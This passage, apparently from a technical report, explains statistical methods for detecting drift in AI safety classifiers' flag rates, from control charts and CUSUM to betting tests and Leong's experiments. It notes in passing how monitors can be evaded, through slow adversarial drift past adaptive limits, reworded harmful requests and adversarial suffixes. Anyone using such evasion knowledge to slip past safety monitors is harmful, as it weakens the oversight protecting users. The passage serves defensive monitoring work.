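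Measurements of the same traffic are rarely independent. The mean score and the flag rate rise together, for example, so false alarms tend to be fewer than the formula predicts but arrive several at a time. Five alarms in one morning may come from a single event.

### Run rules

A single limit uses only the latest batch, whereas run rules look for patterns across several. The well-known Western Electric rules, named after the telephone equipment maker, add three patterns to the three-sigma limit: two of the last three points more than two standard errors from the mean on the same side, four of the last five more than one standard error from the mean on the same side, or eight in a row on one side of the mean. The statistician Lloyd Nelson published a set of eight rules in 1984, one of which requires nine points in a row on one side instead of eight.

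The nine-point rule would detect the smaller loss of recall described above sooner than the three-sigma limit. When recall falls from 90% to 80%, about three-quarters of days have fewer flags than the reference mean. A run of nine such days takes a month and a half to appear, on average, while the three-sigma limit takes about four months to trigger an alarm. On steady traffic, the nine-point rule alone gives a false alarm about once in 511 checks, and the two rules together give one about once in 215.

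Each additional rule adds more false alarms. NIST reports that the full Western Electric set raises the false alarm rate from one in 371 points to about one in 92, and that some users take the extra signals less seriously. Minitab's *Assistant Binomial and Poisson Capability*, a technical paper from a maker of statistics software, compared four tests on charts of proportions and counts and found the three-sigma limit and the nine-point run the most useful. That pair seems a sensible default for a flag rate. Operators should choose their rules before looking at the data, because someone who tries enough patterns on past traffic will find one that fits.

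Run rules are more sensitive to an error in the reference mean. If the estimated mean is a little too high, most ordinary days fall below it, and the monitor soon reports a long run. Run rules also assume that successive days are independent, which is often untrue of traffic. CUSUM charts add up small deviations instead of counting days and usually detect slow changes more efficiently.

### When the formula fails

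The false-alarm rates above hold only if traffic behaves as the formula assumes. Several common features of real traffic violate those assumptions, and most of them make the calculated standard error too small.

Weekly cycles are the easiest to spot. Suppose the flag rate averages 2.1% on weekdays and 1.75% at weekends, for an overall mean of 2%. About one weekend day in ten would then fall below the lower limit of 1.58% by chance alone. The operator can compare Saturdays only with earlier Saturdays, but 25 Saturdays take almost half a year to collect, and Anhøj, Taylor and Mohammed (2026) warn in *The I′-chart*, a study of control charts for hospitals, that limits become less reliable with fewer than about 20 to 25 points. Another method needs less data. It estimates the usual difference between weekdays and weekends from the whole window, subtracts it from each day's rate and charts the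 remainder.

Messages from the same person also tend to resemble each other. Someone who tries to get help with an attack may send 20 versions of the same request in one session, and the detector may flag most of them. Those flags carry less information than 20 flags from different people. If sessions contain m messages each, and ρ is the correlation between the flags of two messages in the same session, the standard error grows by a factor of

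√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With m = 20 and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 1.7. The z-score for the day at 2.5% then falls from 3.57 to 2.1. A monitor that ignores sessions gives a false alarm on about one day in 13. Counting flagged users or sessions instead of flagged messages removes most of the problem.

### More variation than the binomial allows

Even if messages are independent, the true flag rate may change slightly from day to day with the news, school holidays or the mix of customers. Observed rates then vary more than the binomial distribution predicts, which statisticians call overdispersion. It matters most for large services. Suppose the true rate has a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points across ordinary days. At 10,000 messages a day, this raises the standard deviation of the observed rate only from 0.14 to 0.17 points. At a million, the increase is from 0.014 to 0.10 points, about seven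 times the calculated standard error. The day at 2.05%, which had a z of 3.57, is then only half a standard deviation from the mean, well within ordinary variation.

*Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* lists, for 20 weeks, how many of roughly 280,000 weekly emergency patients at English hospitals were seen within four hours. The overall share was 95.3%, and the binomial standard error for a week of that size is 0.04 points. Sixteen of the 20 weeks fall outside the three-sigma limits based on that error, although the weekly shares range only from 94.6% to 96.2%.

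Laney, in *P-Charts and U-Charts Work (But Only Sometimes)*, gives a remedy that measures the extra variation instead of assuming it away. It takes four steps:

1. Compute the ordinary z for each batch in the reference window.
2. Take the absolute difference between each z and the one before it.
3. Average these differences and divide by 1.128, a constant that turns the average difference between two normal values into a standard deviation. Call the result σ_z.
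4. Set the limits at p ± 3 × σ_z × √(p(1 − p) / n).

If the data are binomial, σ_z is close to 1 and the limits hardly change. For the hospital data, σ_z is about 10.6, which widens the limits to roughly 94.0% and 96.6%, and all 20 weeks fall inside them. According to *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups*, Laney recommends his chart as a general default because the adjustment has so little effect when it isn't needed. That advice looks right for a detector with heavy traffic, since the plain formula would raise alarms almost daily.

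If the adjusted chart's limits are ten times wider, it misses changes ten times larger. Step 2 also uses only neighbouring days, so it underestimates the spread when the flag rate changes slowly and neighbouring days are alike. Anhøj and colleagues caution against using this kind of chart on strongly seasonal or autocorrelated measurements without first removing the pattern.

Their study also shows why limits must depend on batch size. A Danish clinic charted the monthly average of a blood-sugar measure in children with diabetes, and April 2020 looked abnormal. The first Covid-19 lockdown had meant far fewer visits that month, so the average was less precise than usual. Once the limits accounted for the number of patients, the point fell inside them. A chatbot for office workers similarly gets fewer messages every December. At 2,500 messages, a flag rate of 2.5% has a z of only 1.8.

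### Skewed data and rare flags

A faulty day in the reference window can disable a monitor. Suppose 27 of 28 reference days have a flag rate near 2%, and on the other day a bug pushed it to 20%. The mean of the daily rates rises to 2.6% and their standard deviation to 3.4 points. If the monitor uses these figures, a later day at 5% has a z of 0.7. A median-based z-score resists this kind of damage:

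z = (x − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the reference days from their median. The constant makes the result match the ordinary z when the data are normal. If the median rate is 2% and the MAD is 0.1 percentage points, the day at 5% has a z of 20. This version works on daily summaries but often fails on individual scores. When more than half of all messages receive the same score, the MAD is zero and the formula divides by zero.

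Three-sigma limits can also miss a drop in flags when flags are rare. The chained production system described earlier, which refuses 0.05% of its traffic, would refuse about five messages in 10,000. A count with a mean of five has a standard deviation of about 2.2, so the limits are 11.7 and −1.7. Because a count can't fall below zero, the system could stop refusing anything and still be within the limits. NIST points out that a chart of counts has no lower limit whenever the mean is below nine.

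The upper limit is wrong too. Small counts are skewed towards high values, and a count of 12 or more turns up by chance about 0.55% of the time, four times as often as the normal distribution predicts for one side. An exact test adds up the probabilities of the counts themselves instead of using the normal approximation. To keep the risk below the intended 0.135%, it would set off the alarm at 14 refusals instead of 12. It can also count days with no refusals as evidence. One such day has a probability of 0.7%, which is unusual but not conclusive, while two in a row have a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Adding up a week's refusals is another option. It gives a mean of 35 and a workable lower limit of about 17, but it delays the alarm.

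### Setting limits by replay

An operator can set the alarm threshold by replaying normal traffic through the monitor instead of using a formula. Leong ran 50 streams with no shift through his monitor, recorded the highest value of the statistic in each, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of those values. This threshold controls the false-alarm rate over a whole stream rather than at a single check. It also accounts for the dependence between successive windows, which share most of their messages. With only 50 streams, though, the 97th percentile depends on the two or three highest values, so the threshold is imprecise.

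Sandoval and Topcu used more replays. They estimated normal behaviour from the first 2,000 items of the deployed stream and used that estimate to generate 4,000 artificial streams of 19,000 items each. They then set thresholds with a stated false-alarm allowance of 0.30 over 19,000 items. Their monitor counts items whose scores fall below fixed boundaries and allows for the error in estimating the normal count from only 2,000 items.

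Replay does not require assuming a particular distribution, but it can only reproduce variation that the reference data contain. On a service with 10,000 messages a day, the first 2,000 items might cover five hours of one morning, so streams generated from them would include no evening or weekend traffic. False alarms rose more than fivefold on mixed traffic when Leong did not recalibrate the thresholds.

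### Frozen and rolling references

The reference mean is also an estimate, and its error adds to the error of the new batch. If the reference contains N messages, the standard error of the difference is √(1 + n/N) times that of the new batch alone. With a single day as the reference, N equals n and the factor is 1.41. Including this factor gives the day at 2.5% a z of 2.5, and a monitor that ignores it gives a false alarm about once in 29 checks. With four weeks as the reference, the factor is 1.02, which is negligible. Shewhart's rule of thumb was to use at least 25 samples taken under the same conditions.

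A longer reference window reduces this error, but the operator still has to decide whether to keep the window fixed. A frozen reference uses the same window for as long as the monitor runs. Leong froze the first 100 or 200 scores of each stream and considered this critical to the validity of his sequential tests, because a reference that moves during a test can incorporate the change the test is meant to detect.

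In a live service, a frozen reference becomes outdated. Suppose a new customer joins, and its harmless but unusual messages permanently raise the flag rate from 2% to 2.5%. The monitor would then raise an alarm on about seven days in ten, and the people receiving the alarms would soon ignore them. The two experiments on safety classifiers were too short to run into this problem. Leong's shifted streams were 800 items long, and Sandoval and Topcu monitored 19,000 items, which would be two days' traffic on the example service.

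A rolling reference uses the most recent days, so it adjusts to the new customer once the window has moved past the change. The same adjustment hides slow drift. Suppose the flag rate falls by 0.01 points a day. With a frozen reference, it reaches the lower limit of 1.58% on day 42. With a seven-day rolling reference, the reference mean stays only about 0.04 points above the current day's rate, so z stays near −0.3. By day 40 the flag rate is 1.6%, the level at which the example detector's recall had fallen to 50%, but the rolling chart still looks almost the same as on steady traffic. A four-week rolling window does better because it keeps z near −1. About one day in 40 then crosses the limit by chance, but each alarm looks like a random false one.

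*Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) proves a related result for systems in which several AI agents learn as they work. These systems need a chart with adaptive limits, because legitimate learning would trigger alarms on a chart with fixed limits, but an adversary who changes slowly enough can evade the adaptive chart. The paper concludes that such systems need more than one chart. Its proof concerns a different statistic, so it doesn't apply directly to flag rates, but the arithmetic above leads to the same trade-off.

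An operator can run a rolling and a frozen reference on the same measurement. The rolling reference catches sudden changes, and the frozen one shows how far the traffic has moved in total. The frozen reference still needs replacing from time to time, but NIST advises doing so only for a compelling reason, such as a major change to the process or at least 30 further points collected without any known change. A product launch would qualify, but a run of alarms would not, because resetting the reference during an unexplained decline in the flag rate makes the lower rate the baseline.

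## Which statistics catch slow changes and changes of shape?

A daily z-score uses only one day's traffic, so a small change can last for weeks without any single day crossing the limit. A z-score on a mean also misses changes in the distribution of scores that leave the average the same. CUSUM charts and weighted moving averages address the first problem by combining data from several days, and comparisons of whole distributions address the second.

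### Adding up small deviations

Suppose the example detector's recall falls from 90% to 70%. It now catches 70 harmful messages a day instead of 90 and still flags 110 harmless ones, so the flag rate over 10,000 daily messages drops from 2.0% to 1.8%, and z averages about −1.4. The lower three-sigma limit is 158 flags, and the daily count, which now averages 180, falls below it on about one day in 20. The chart therefore takes about 20 days on average to raise an alarm, and about 400 more harmful messages get through before then.

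The British statistician E. S. Page published a faster method in 1954. His CUSUM chart, short for cumulative sum, adds up the daily deviations. For a drop in the flag rate, the formula is

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} − z_t − k)

C starts at zero, and the monitor raises an alarm when it passes a limit h. The constant k, the allowance, comes off the sum every day so that ordinary variation doesn't build up. A second sum, with the sign of z reversed, watches for increases. The usual settings are k = 0.5 and h = 5. Here are six invented days with an average of 180 flags:

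| Day | Flags | z | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 183 | −1.21 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 196 | −0.29 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 170 | −2.14 | 2.14 |
| 4 | 178 | −1.57 | 3.21 |
| 5 | 187 | −0.93 | 3.64 |
| 6 | 166 | −2.43 | 5.57 |

None of these daily counts is below 158, but the sum passes 5 on day 6. That delay is typical, since JMP's statistics software guide *Using ARL (Average Run Length)* gives an average of 5.75 checks for a similar shift of 1.5 standard errors. The same table gives 15.97 checks for the three-sigma chart, which looks like a misprint because the guide's formula gives 14.97. At z = −1.43, that formula gives 17 days. The estimate of 20 days is slightly higher because daily counts vary less around 180 than around 200, which makes very low counts rarer.

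This CUSUM is faster without raising more false alarms. On steady traffic, it gives one about every 465 checks, compared with about every 370 for a three-sigma chart, according to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter. The CUSUM also detects the smaller loss from the previous section, where recall fell from 90% to 80%, sooner than the other methods. It takes a little under three weeks on average, compared with a month and a half for the nine-point run rule and four months for the three-sigma limit.

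When the alarm comes, engineers can also use the sum to estimate the new level. The textbook's formula divides C by the number of days since C was last zero, adds k, and subtracts the result, which is in standard errors, from the old level. Here that gives 2.0 − 0.14 × (0.5 + 5.57/6), or 1.80%. The last day C was zero is a rough date for the start of the change, which engineers can compare with their release log.

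### Tuning a CUSUM

The allowance, k, should be half the shift the operator most wants to catch, measured in standard errors. *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of university lecture slides, explains that this choice detects that shift with the shortest delay of any CUSUM with the same interval between false alarms. A smaller k suits smaller shifts but reacts more slowly to large ones. Once k is fixed, the threshold, h, sets the trade-off between delay and false alarms.

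The plain chart detects large shifts faster. It catches a shift of four standard errors in an average of 1.2 checks, compared with 2.0 for the CUSUM. Operators can run both on the same measurement. If their false alarms rarely coincide, the pair gives a false alarm about every 200 checks.

The main weakness of a CUSUM is its sensitivity to an error in the reference mean, because it adds that error to its running total every day. JMP's table shows that an error of a quarter of a standard error cuts the interval between false alarms from 465 checks to 139. On the example service, that is only 0.035 percentage points, and chance alone produces an error at least that large in about one in five four-week reference windows and about one in 45 twelve-week windows. Overdispersion and weekly cycles have a similar effect, so the operator should correct for both before adding up the z-scores.

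The choice between a frozen and a rolling reference matters as much for a CUSUM as for a plain chart. If the flag rate again falls by 0.01 percentage points a day, and we ignore chance variation, a three-sigma chart with a frozen reference crosses its limit on day 42. A CUSUM with the same reference passes 5 on day 19, when the flag rate is 1.81%. With a seven-day rolling reference, z stays near −0.3, which is smaller in size than the allowance, so the CUSUM hardly rises.

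After a repair, an operator can find out sooner whether it worked by restarting the sum at h/2 instead of zero. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* reports that this head start cuts the average delay for a shift of one standard error from 10.4 checks to 6.35, while the false-alarm interval falls only from 465 to 430.

### Weighted moving averages

An exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, smooths the daily measurements:

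Z_t = λ x_t + (1 − λ) Z_{t−1}

Here x_t is the day's flag rate and λ is the weight of the newest day. With λ = 0.2, today counts for 20%, yesterday for 16%, the day before for 12.8%, and so on. The monitor raises an alarm when Z leaves the range

μ ± L × σ × √(λ / (2 − λ))

where μ is the reference rate, σ its daily standard error and L a constant that sets the false-alarm interval. With λ = 0.2 the square root is one-third, so Z varies as much as a plain average of nine days. Setting L = 2.938 puts the limits at 1.86% and 2.14%. On the six days in the table, Z falls from 2.00% to 1.84% and crosses the lower limit on day 6, just as the CUSUM does.

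The textbook chapter gives the average number of checks before an alarm for all three charts:

| Shift, in standard errors | Three-sigma chart | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) | EWMA (λ = 0.2, L = 2.938) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

*Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes* (Lucas and Saccucci, 1990) also found, in a wider comparison, that the two methods had similar delays. The choice between them is mostly a matter of convenience. An EWMA is easier to read on a dashboard because it estimates the current flag rate, while a CUSUM gives a better idea of when the change began.

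To tune an EWMA, Lucas and Saccucci recommend choosing an acceptable interval between false alarms and a shift to detect, then looking up the weight λ that detects that shift fastest. With an average of 500 checks between false alarms, a λ of 0.2 detects a shift of 1.5 standard errors in an average of 5.5 checks, compared with 17.9 for a chart that uses each day's value alone. Lowering λ to 0.05 cuts the delay for a shift of half a standard error from 42 checks to 29 but raises the delay for a shift of three standard errors from 2.4 to 3.5.

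They also find the EWMA useful when the true level varies from batch to batch, as in the overdispersed traffic described earlier. Averaging over several days reduces that variation if the daily movements are independent, but using larger batches does not.

### When the mean stays the same

CUSUM and EWMA track a mean or a rate, so neither detects a change that leaves that mean or rate unchanged. The table below groups the example detector's scores into five bins. The reference column has the mean of 0.08 and the flag rate of 2% used so far.

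| Score | Average score in bin | Reference share | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.05 | 0.01 | 64% | 67.5% |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.07 | 18% | 17.5% |
| 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.20 | 12% | 7% |
| 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.50 | 4% | 6% |
| 0.70 to 1 | 0.85 | 2% | 2% |

The mean is still 0.08 and the flag rate is still 2%, so none of the charts described so far would signal a change. But 600 messages a day now score between 0.30 and 0.70, up from 400. Harmful requests land in this range when users have reworded them just enough to pass. The additional 200 messages might be such requests or harmless questions on a sensitive topic, so someone should read a sample of them.

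### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic compares two distributions through their cumulative shares. Write F(s) for the share of messages with a score of s or less. Then

D = the largest value of |F_new(s) − F_ref(s)| over all scores s

The cumulative shares at the upper edges of the first four bins are 64%, 82%, 94% and 98% for the reference scores, and 67.5%, 85%, 92% and 98% for the new ones. The largest gap is 3.5 points, at a score of 0.05. D could be somewhat larger if calculated from the individual scores instead of bins.

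With n new messages and N in the reference, the standard approximation of the limit for D is 1.82 × √(1/n + 1/N) at a false-alarm probability of 0.27% per test. For one day's messages and a four-week reference, the limit is about 1.85 points, so a gap of 3.5 points raises an alarm. For 1,000 new messages, the limit is 5.8 points, and the test would usually miss the same change.

The KS statistic suits detector scores because it requires no bins or assumptions about the shape of the distribution. The operator chooses only the window and the limit. Leong compared the most recent 100 or 200 scores with a frozen reference of the same size, and suppressed alarms until the monitor had processed twice that many scores. At these sizes the formula allows a gap of 18 to 26 points, although Leong set his limits by simulation.

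The KS statistic, D, is insensitive to changes at the ends of the score range, where a detector's flags are. If 50 messages a day move from just below the threshold to just above it, the flag rate rises from 2.0% to 2.5%. That gives a z-score of 3.6, but D is only 0.5 points, below its limit of 1.85. A KS monitor should therefore run alongside a chart of the flag rate. Dolin and colleagues recommend the related Anderson-Darling test when shifts in rare events matter most, because it gives more weight to the tails. For a judge that answers only yes or no, D is the size of the change in the flag rate, so the KS statistic adds no information to the flag-rate chart.

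### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) compares the shares in each bin. If p is a bin's reference share and q its new share,

PSI = sum over bins of (q − p) × ln(q / p)

For the histogram above, the calculation is:

| Score | q − p | ln(q / p) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.053 | 0.0019 |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | −0.005 | −0.028 | 0.0001 |
| 0.10 to 0.30 | −0.050 | −0.539 | 0.0269 |
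| 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.020 | 0.405 | 0.0081 |
| 0.70 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.037 |

No product can be negative, so changes in different bins can't cancel. The products also show where the change happened. Most of the total here comes from the emptier bin between 0.10 and 0.30, although the fuller bin below the threshold matters more for safety.

The index comes from credit scoring, where lenders use it to check whether new applicants still resemble the people whose data they used to build a scorecard. Lenders customarily treat a value below 0.1 as stable, one between 0.1 and 0.25 as worth investigating, and one above 0.25 as a major change. These cut-offs are the industry's rules of thumb. They aren't based on a false-alarm rate for safety classifiers, and they don't change with the number of messages.

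Chance alone gives an average PSI of about (B − 1) × (1/n + 1/N), where B is the number of bins, n is the number of new messages and N is the number of reference messages. With five bins, 10,000 new messages and a four-week reference, that is 0.0004. The value of 0.037 is about 90 times higher, so the change is real, yet the scores would count as stable under the usual rule. With only 100 new messages, PSI would average 0.04 even if traffic had not changed. An operator should set the limit by replaying normal traffic in batches of the size the monitor will use.

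The index also depends on where the bin edges are. Ten equal bins between 0 and 1 would put most of this detector's traffic in one bin and hide any movement inside it. The index is more useful with one edge at the detector's threshold and others just below it, because a message that crosses the threshold then changes bins.

### Jensen-Shannon distance

PSI breaks down when a bin is empty, because the formula then divides by zero or takes the logarithm of zero. The Jensen-Shannon distance avoids this by comparing each distribution with their average, m = (p + q) / 2:

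JSD = √( ½ Σ p log₂(p / m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q / m) )

The sums run over all bins, and an empty bin contributes zero to its own sum. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no bins in common. For the histogram it is 0.08. It responds to much the same changes as PSI. Like PSI, it depends on the choice of bins and has no universal cut-off, so the operator has to set one by replay. Its advantage over PSI is that it stays finite if a software fault fills a bin that was always empty, so the monitor can still compare it with the limit.

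### Comparing embeddings

A new topic can appear in the traffic without changing the scores. The gambling requests that Sangfor's guard missed may have had ordinary scores, but their embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text, could still have formed a distinct group.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) tests for such a group by comparing the similarity of messages within and between two batches:

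MMD² = (average similarity within the reference) + (average similarity within the new batch) − 2 × (average similarity between them)

The averages within a batch leave out each message's comparison with itself. Leong measures the similarity of two embeddings x and y with a Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. With this kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so in principle it responds to any change in the distribution of embeddings.

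In practice, small topics are hard to detect. Suppose traffic contains two topics, one of them gambling, and two messages have similarity 1 if they share a topic and 0 if they don't. If gambling's share of requests rises from p to q, the formula reduces to 2(q − p)². A rise from 0 to 10% gives 0.02, but a rise from 0 to 1% gives only 0.0002, so a topic one-tenth the size produces a signal one-hundredth as strong.

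The operator has to choose σ, the distance at which two messages stop counting as similar. The usual choice is the median distance between reference messages, and Leong fixed it before monitoring began. He set the alarm limit by permutation, randomly splitting the reference embeddings into two groups 1,000 times and recording how large the statistic got by chance. The amount of computation grows with the square of the batch size, so comparing 10,000 new messages with 10,000 old ones requires calculating 100 million similarities. Dolin and colleagues add that tests on high-dimensional data can have little power, and that engineers lack principled guidance for choosing among them.

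### Why repeated tests give false alarms

KS and MMD limits come from tests designed to be run once, but monitoring repeats them. Dolin and colleagues note that these tests also assume independent items from one distribution. Even if each day's batch is fresh and independent, a daily test with a 0.27% false-alarm probability has a 63% chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year.

The problem is harder to correct when each test includes the data from earlier tests. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) demonstrated this in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, using simulated coin flips with a 60% chance of heads. They computed a standard lower confidence bound on the probability of heads, designed to be wrong 10% of the time. When they checked the bound once, at a fixed number of flips, it was wrong about as often as intended. When they recomputed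 it as flips arrived, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once quickly exceeded 10%. If such checks continue long enough, random variation will carry the result past any fixed limit.

An operator could divide the permitted error among the checks, giving half to the first, a quarter to the second, and so on. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that this makes the test too weak, because the permitted error shrinks so fast that the confidence bound stops tightening as data arrive. Shrinking the error more slowly works better but still loses power, because it doesn't account for the overlap between successive tests.

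### Betting against "no change"

Betting tests allow the operator to check after every message without dividing up the error. Imagine someone who starts with one unit of money and bets, message after message, that the flag rate is no longer 2%. Leong gives the rule for updating the bettor's wealth:

W_t = W_{t−1} × (1 + b_t × (x_t − μ₀))

Here x_t is 1 if the detector flags the message and 0 if it doesn't, μ₀ is the reference rate, and b_t is the stake. A negative stake is a bet on fewer flags. If the flag rate is still μ₀, the bets are fair and the bettor's expected wealth stays at 1. Wealth well above 1 is therefore evidence that the rate has changed.

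The monitor raises an alarm when wealth reaches 1/α, for example 100 if α = 0.01. Ville's inequality, a 1939 result, guarantees that

P(W_t ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

Suppose 1,000 people each play the fair game with one unit and stop if they reach 100. Wealth can't be negative, so if more than ten of them were expected to reach 100, the group's expected final wealth would exceed the 1,000 units it started with, which is impossible in a fair game. The guarantee holds for as long as the monitor runs, however often the operator checks it.

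In the running example, the best fixed stake for a drop to 1.8% is −0.102. Each flagged message then multiplies wealth by 0.9, and each unflagged one by 1.00204. A day with 180 flags multiplies wealth by about 2.9, so it passes 100 on the fifth such day. But on an ordinary day with 200 flags, the bettor loses two-thirds of the money. After four ordinary weeks, wealth would take 34 days at the lower flag rate to reach 100. Practical versions adjust the stake to the evidence so far, which reduces these losses but doesn't eliminate the delay they cause.

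CUSUM is closely related to betting tests. For normally distributed z-scores, a CUSUM with k = 0.5 is the logarithm of the wealth of someone who bets on a drop of one standard error and is topped up to one unit whenever their wealth falls below that. The limit of 5 corresponds to a wealth of about 148. The top-ups let the chart respond quickly even after a long quiet period, but they also break Ville's guarantee. CUSUM instead guarantees an average time between false alarms, which is probably more useful for a service that runs for years.

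### What the guarantee requires

Ville's inequality holds for this test under three conditions. The measurements must be bounded, with stakes small enough that wealth can't become negative. The bettor must choose each stake before seeing the next message. And if nothing has changed, the expected value of the next measurement, given everything before it, must equal μ₀.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. Weekly cycles violate it, and so do repeated requests from one user, because one flag makes the next more likely. Using an estimated μ₀ also violates it. The flag rate from a four-week reference is typically off by about 0.03 points by chance, and a bettor with the best stake for that error would reach 100 in about 200 days even if nothing had changed. Leong acknowledges this weakness in his own betting test, which used the mean of 500 reference scores as μ₀. The guarantee also fails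 for sliding windows.

### Tracking errors instead of inputs

A betting test on flags still detects any change in the flag rate, harmful or not. Podkopaev and Ramdas test whether the detector makes more errors, for which they need true labels on at least some of the traffic. The operator picks a loss, such as 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, and a tolerance ε. The null hypothesis is

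average loss after deployment ≤ average loss before deployment + ε

The operator uses a labelled sample taken before deployment to calculate an upper confidence bound on the classifier's loss at that time. As labels arrive after deployment, the monitor updates a lower bound on the new loss that remains valid at every check. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus ε, the increase in loss that the operator tolerates. Using an upper bound for the earlier loss accounts for the error in estimating it from a sample. The method requires a bounded loss but allows labels to arrive late, and one version also allows the traffic to keep drifting.

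In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained an image classifier on clean handwritten digits and tested it on distorted ones, tolerating a drop in accuracy of up to ten percentage points. Only one of the distortions they tried, moving the digit within the image, consistently raised an alarm, although it looked the mildest to a person. How different the images looked was a poor guide to how much accuracy would fall.

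For a safety classifier, the loss should be the miss rate among harmful messages, because the share of wrong decisions can barely change even when recall drops sharply. If recall in the example falls from 90% to 50%, the share of wrong decisions rises only from 1.2% to 1.6%, so a tolerance of five percentage points would never trigger an alarm. If the detector stopped flagging altogether, that share would fall to 1%. Measuring the miss rate requires a steady supply of messages that someone has confirmed to be harmful.

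Later work uses the same framing. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that its method's expected detection delay is inversely related to the increase in loss, so it detects the most damaging shifts fastest. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests the average loss since deployment, which rises slowly when a detector has worked well for a long time before failing.

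### WATCH

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses betting and tries to ignore harmless change. It gives each labelled calibration item a strangeness score, such as the gap between the model's prediction and the true label, and then ranks each new item's score among them. If only about 5% of the scores are as high as the new one, the item's p-value is about 0.05. When the data haven't changed, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A bet on small p-values multiplies wealth by 1.5 − p, so a p-value of 0.05 turns one unit into 1.45.

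A basic version of this test raises an alarm for any change. WATCH therefore runs a second betting test on the inputs alone. When that test finds a shift, WATCH reweights the calibration items to resemble the new traffic and continues the main test with the new weights. If the main test raises no alarm, the change was mild enough for reweighting to handle. If both tests raise an alarm, the inputs have probably changed too much for reweighting to work. If only the main test raises an alarm, that points to concept drift.

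On medical spending data with a harmless shift in the inputs, the basic test raised unnecessary alarms and WATCH did not. On harmful shifts in three datasets, WATCH raised an alarm after 116 to 190 items on average, while the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas took 537 to 803. Both were limited to a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. When Prinster and colleagues instead fixed the average time between false alarms at 20,000 items, most of the difference disappeared. WATCH took 102, 156 and 143 items, and the best version of the other method took 111, 154 and 193.

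The developers of WATCH ran these comparisons on tables of numbers and small images, not text. Earlier versions of the paper also omitted an assumption, and Prinster and colleagues later published a counterexample to their original theorem. The corrected theorem assumes that each new item may depend on which items came before it but not on their order. They say the correction does not affect the experiments.

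The main test needs a true label for every item it uses, so it can't be run on most moderation traffic. An operator could run it on a labelled sample, but the delay would then be measured in labelled items. At 100 labels a day, a delay of 116 to 190 items would last between one and two days. The sample would also have to contain enough harmful messages for missed harm to affect the result.

### Matching the statistic to the change

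| Type of change | Statistic | What to set | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, sudden jump in a mean or rate | Daily z-score | Limit, batch size | Slow on small shifts |
| Small shift that lasts | CUSUM | Allowance k, limit h | Adds up any error in the reference mean |
| Small shift or slow decline, with a readable current level | EWMA | Weight λ, limit L | Slower than a z-score on large jumps |
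| Scores move but the mean stays | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Window, limit | Weak near the flagging threshold |
| Scores move between known bands | PSI or Jensen-Shannon distance | Bins, limit for the batch size | Hides movement inside a bin |
| New topics with ordinary scores | MMD on embeddings | Similarity scale, batch size | Costly, and weak on small topics |
| Any lasting change in a mean, with a lifetime limit on false alarms | Betting test | α, staking rule | Needs the exact reference mean |
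| More errors | Risk tracking (Podkopaev and Ramdas) | Loss, tolerance | Needs true labels |
| More errors, separated from mild changes in inputs | WATCH (Prinster and colleagues) | Strangeness score, reweighting | Needs a label for every item tested |

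## How well do these monitors work on real safety classifiers?

Most of the delays given so far come from formulas that assume independent measurements with a known distribution. For safety classifiers, the main experimental evidence comes from Leong, who ran a Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) monitor on 800 simulated streams of prompts. It usually raised an alarm within 50 items of the change, but the change was extreme, from entirely harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. The same kind of monitor did much worse when only a small share of the traffic changed, or when the harmless traffic was more varied than the calibration data.

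### The 800 streams

Leong tested four classifiers. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are small encoders, models that turn a text into a vector and compute a score from it, with 86 million parameters each. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are guard models with 8 and 9 billion. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts and continued with 300 shifted ones, all of one kind:

- Paraphrases: harmful prompts that the language model GPT-4o had reworded.
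- Singlish: harmful prompts in Singapore's colloquial English, which mixes in words from other languages.
- Long contexts: harmful passages inside long harmless texts.
- Public jailbreaks: real jailbreak prompts from public collections.
- Adversarial suffixes: harmful prompts followed by a string that an automated search had chosen to lower DeBERTa's score.

Leong tested four classifiers on five kinds of shift, using 20 random seeds and two window sizes, for a total of 800 runs. The window and the frozen reference each held 100 or 200 scores. Each run also had a control stream of 500 harmless prompts with no shift. Leong counted a detection as validated only if the first alarm came after the shift began and the control stream triggered no alarm.

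By this measure the monitor succeeded in 694 of the 800 runs, or 86.8%. It raised an alarm in every shifted stream, so the 106 failures were all false alarms. In 68 runs the first alarm came before the shift, and in 45 the monitor raised an alarm in the control stream; 7 runs are counted in both groups. The table gives the average delay, in items, for the validated detections over both window sizes.

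| Shift | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
| Singlish | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
| Long contexts | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
| Public jailbreaks | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
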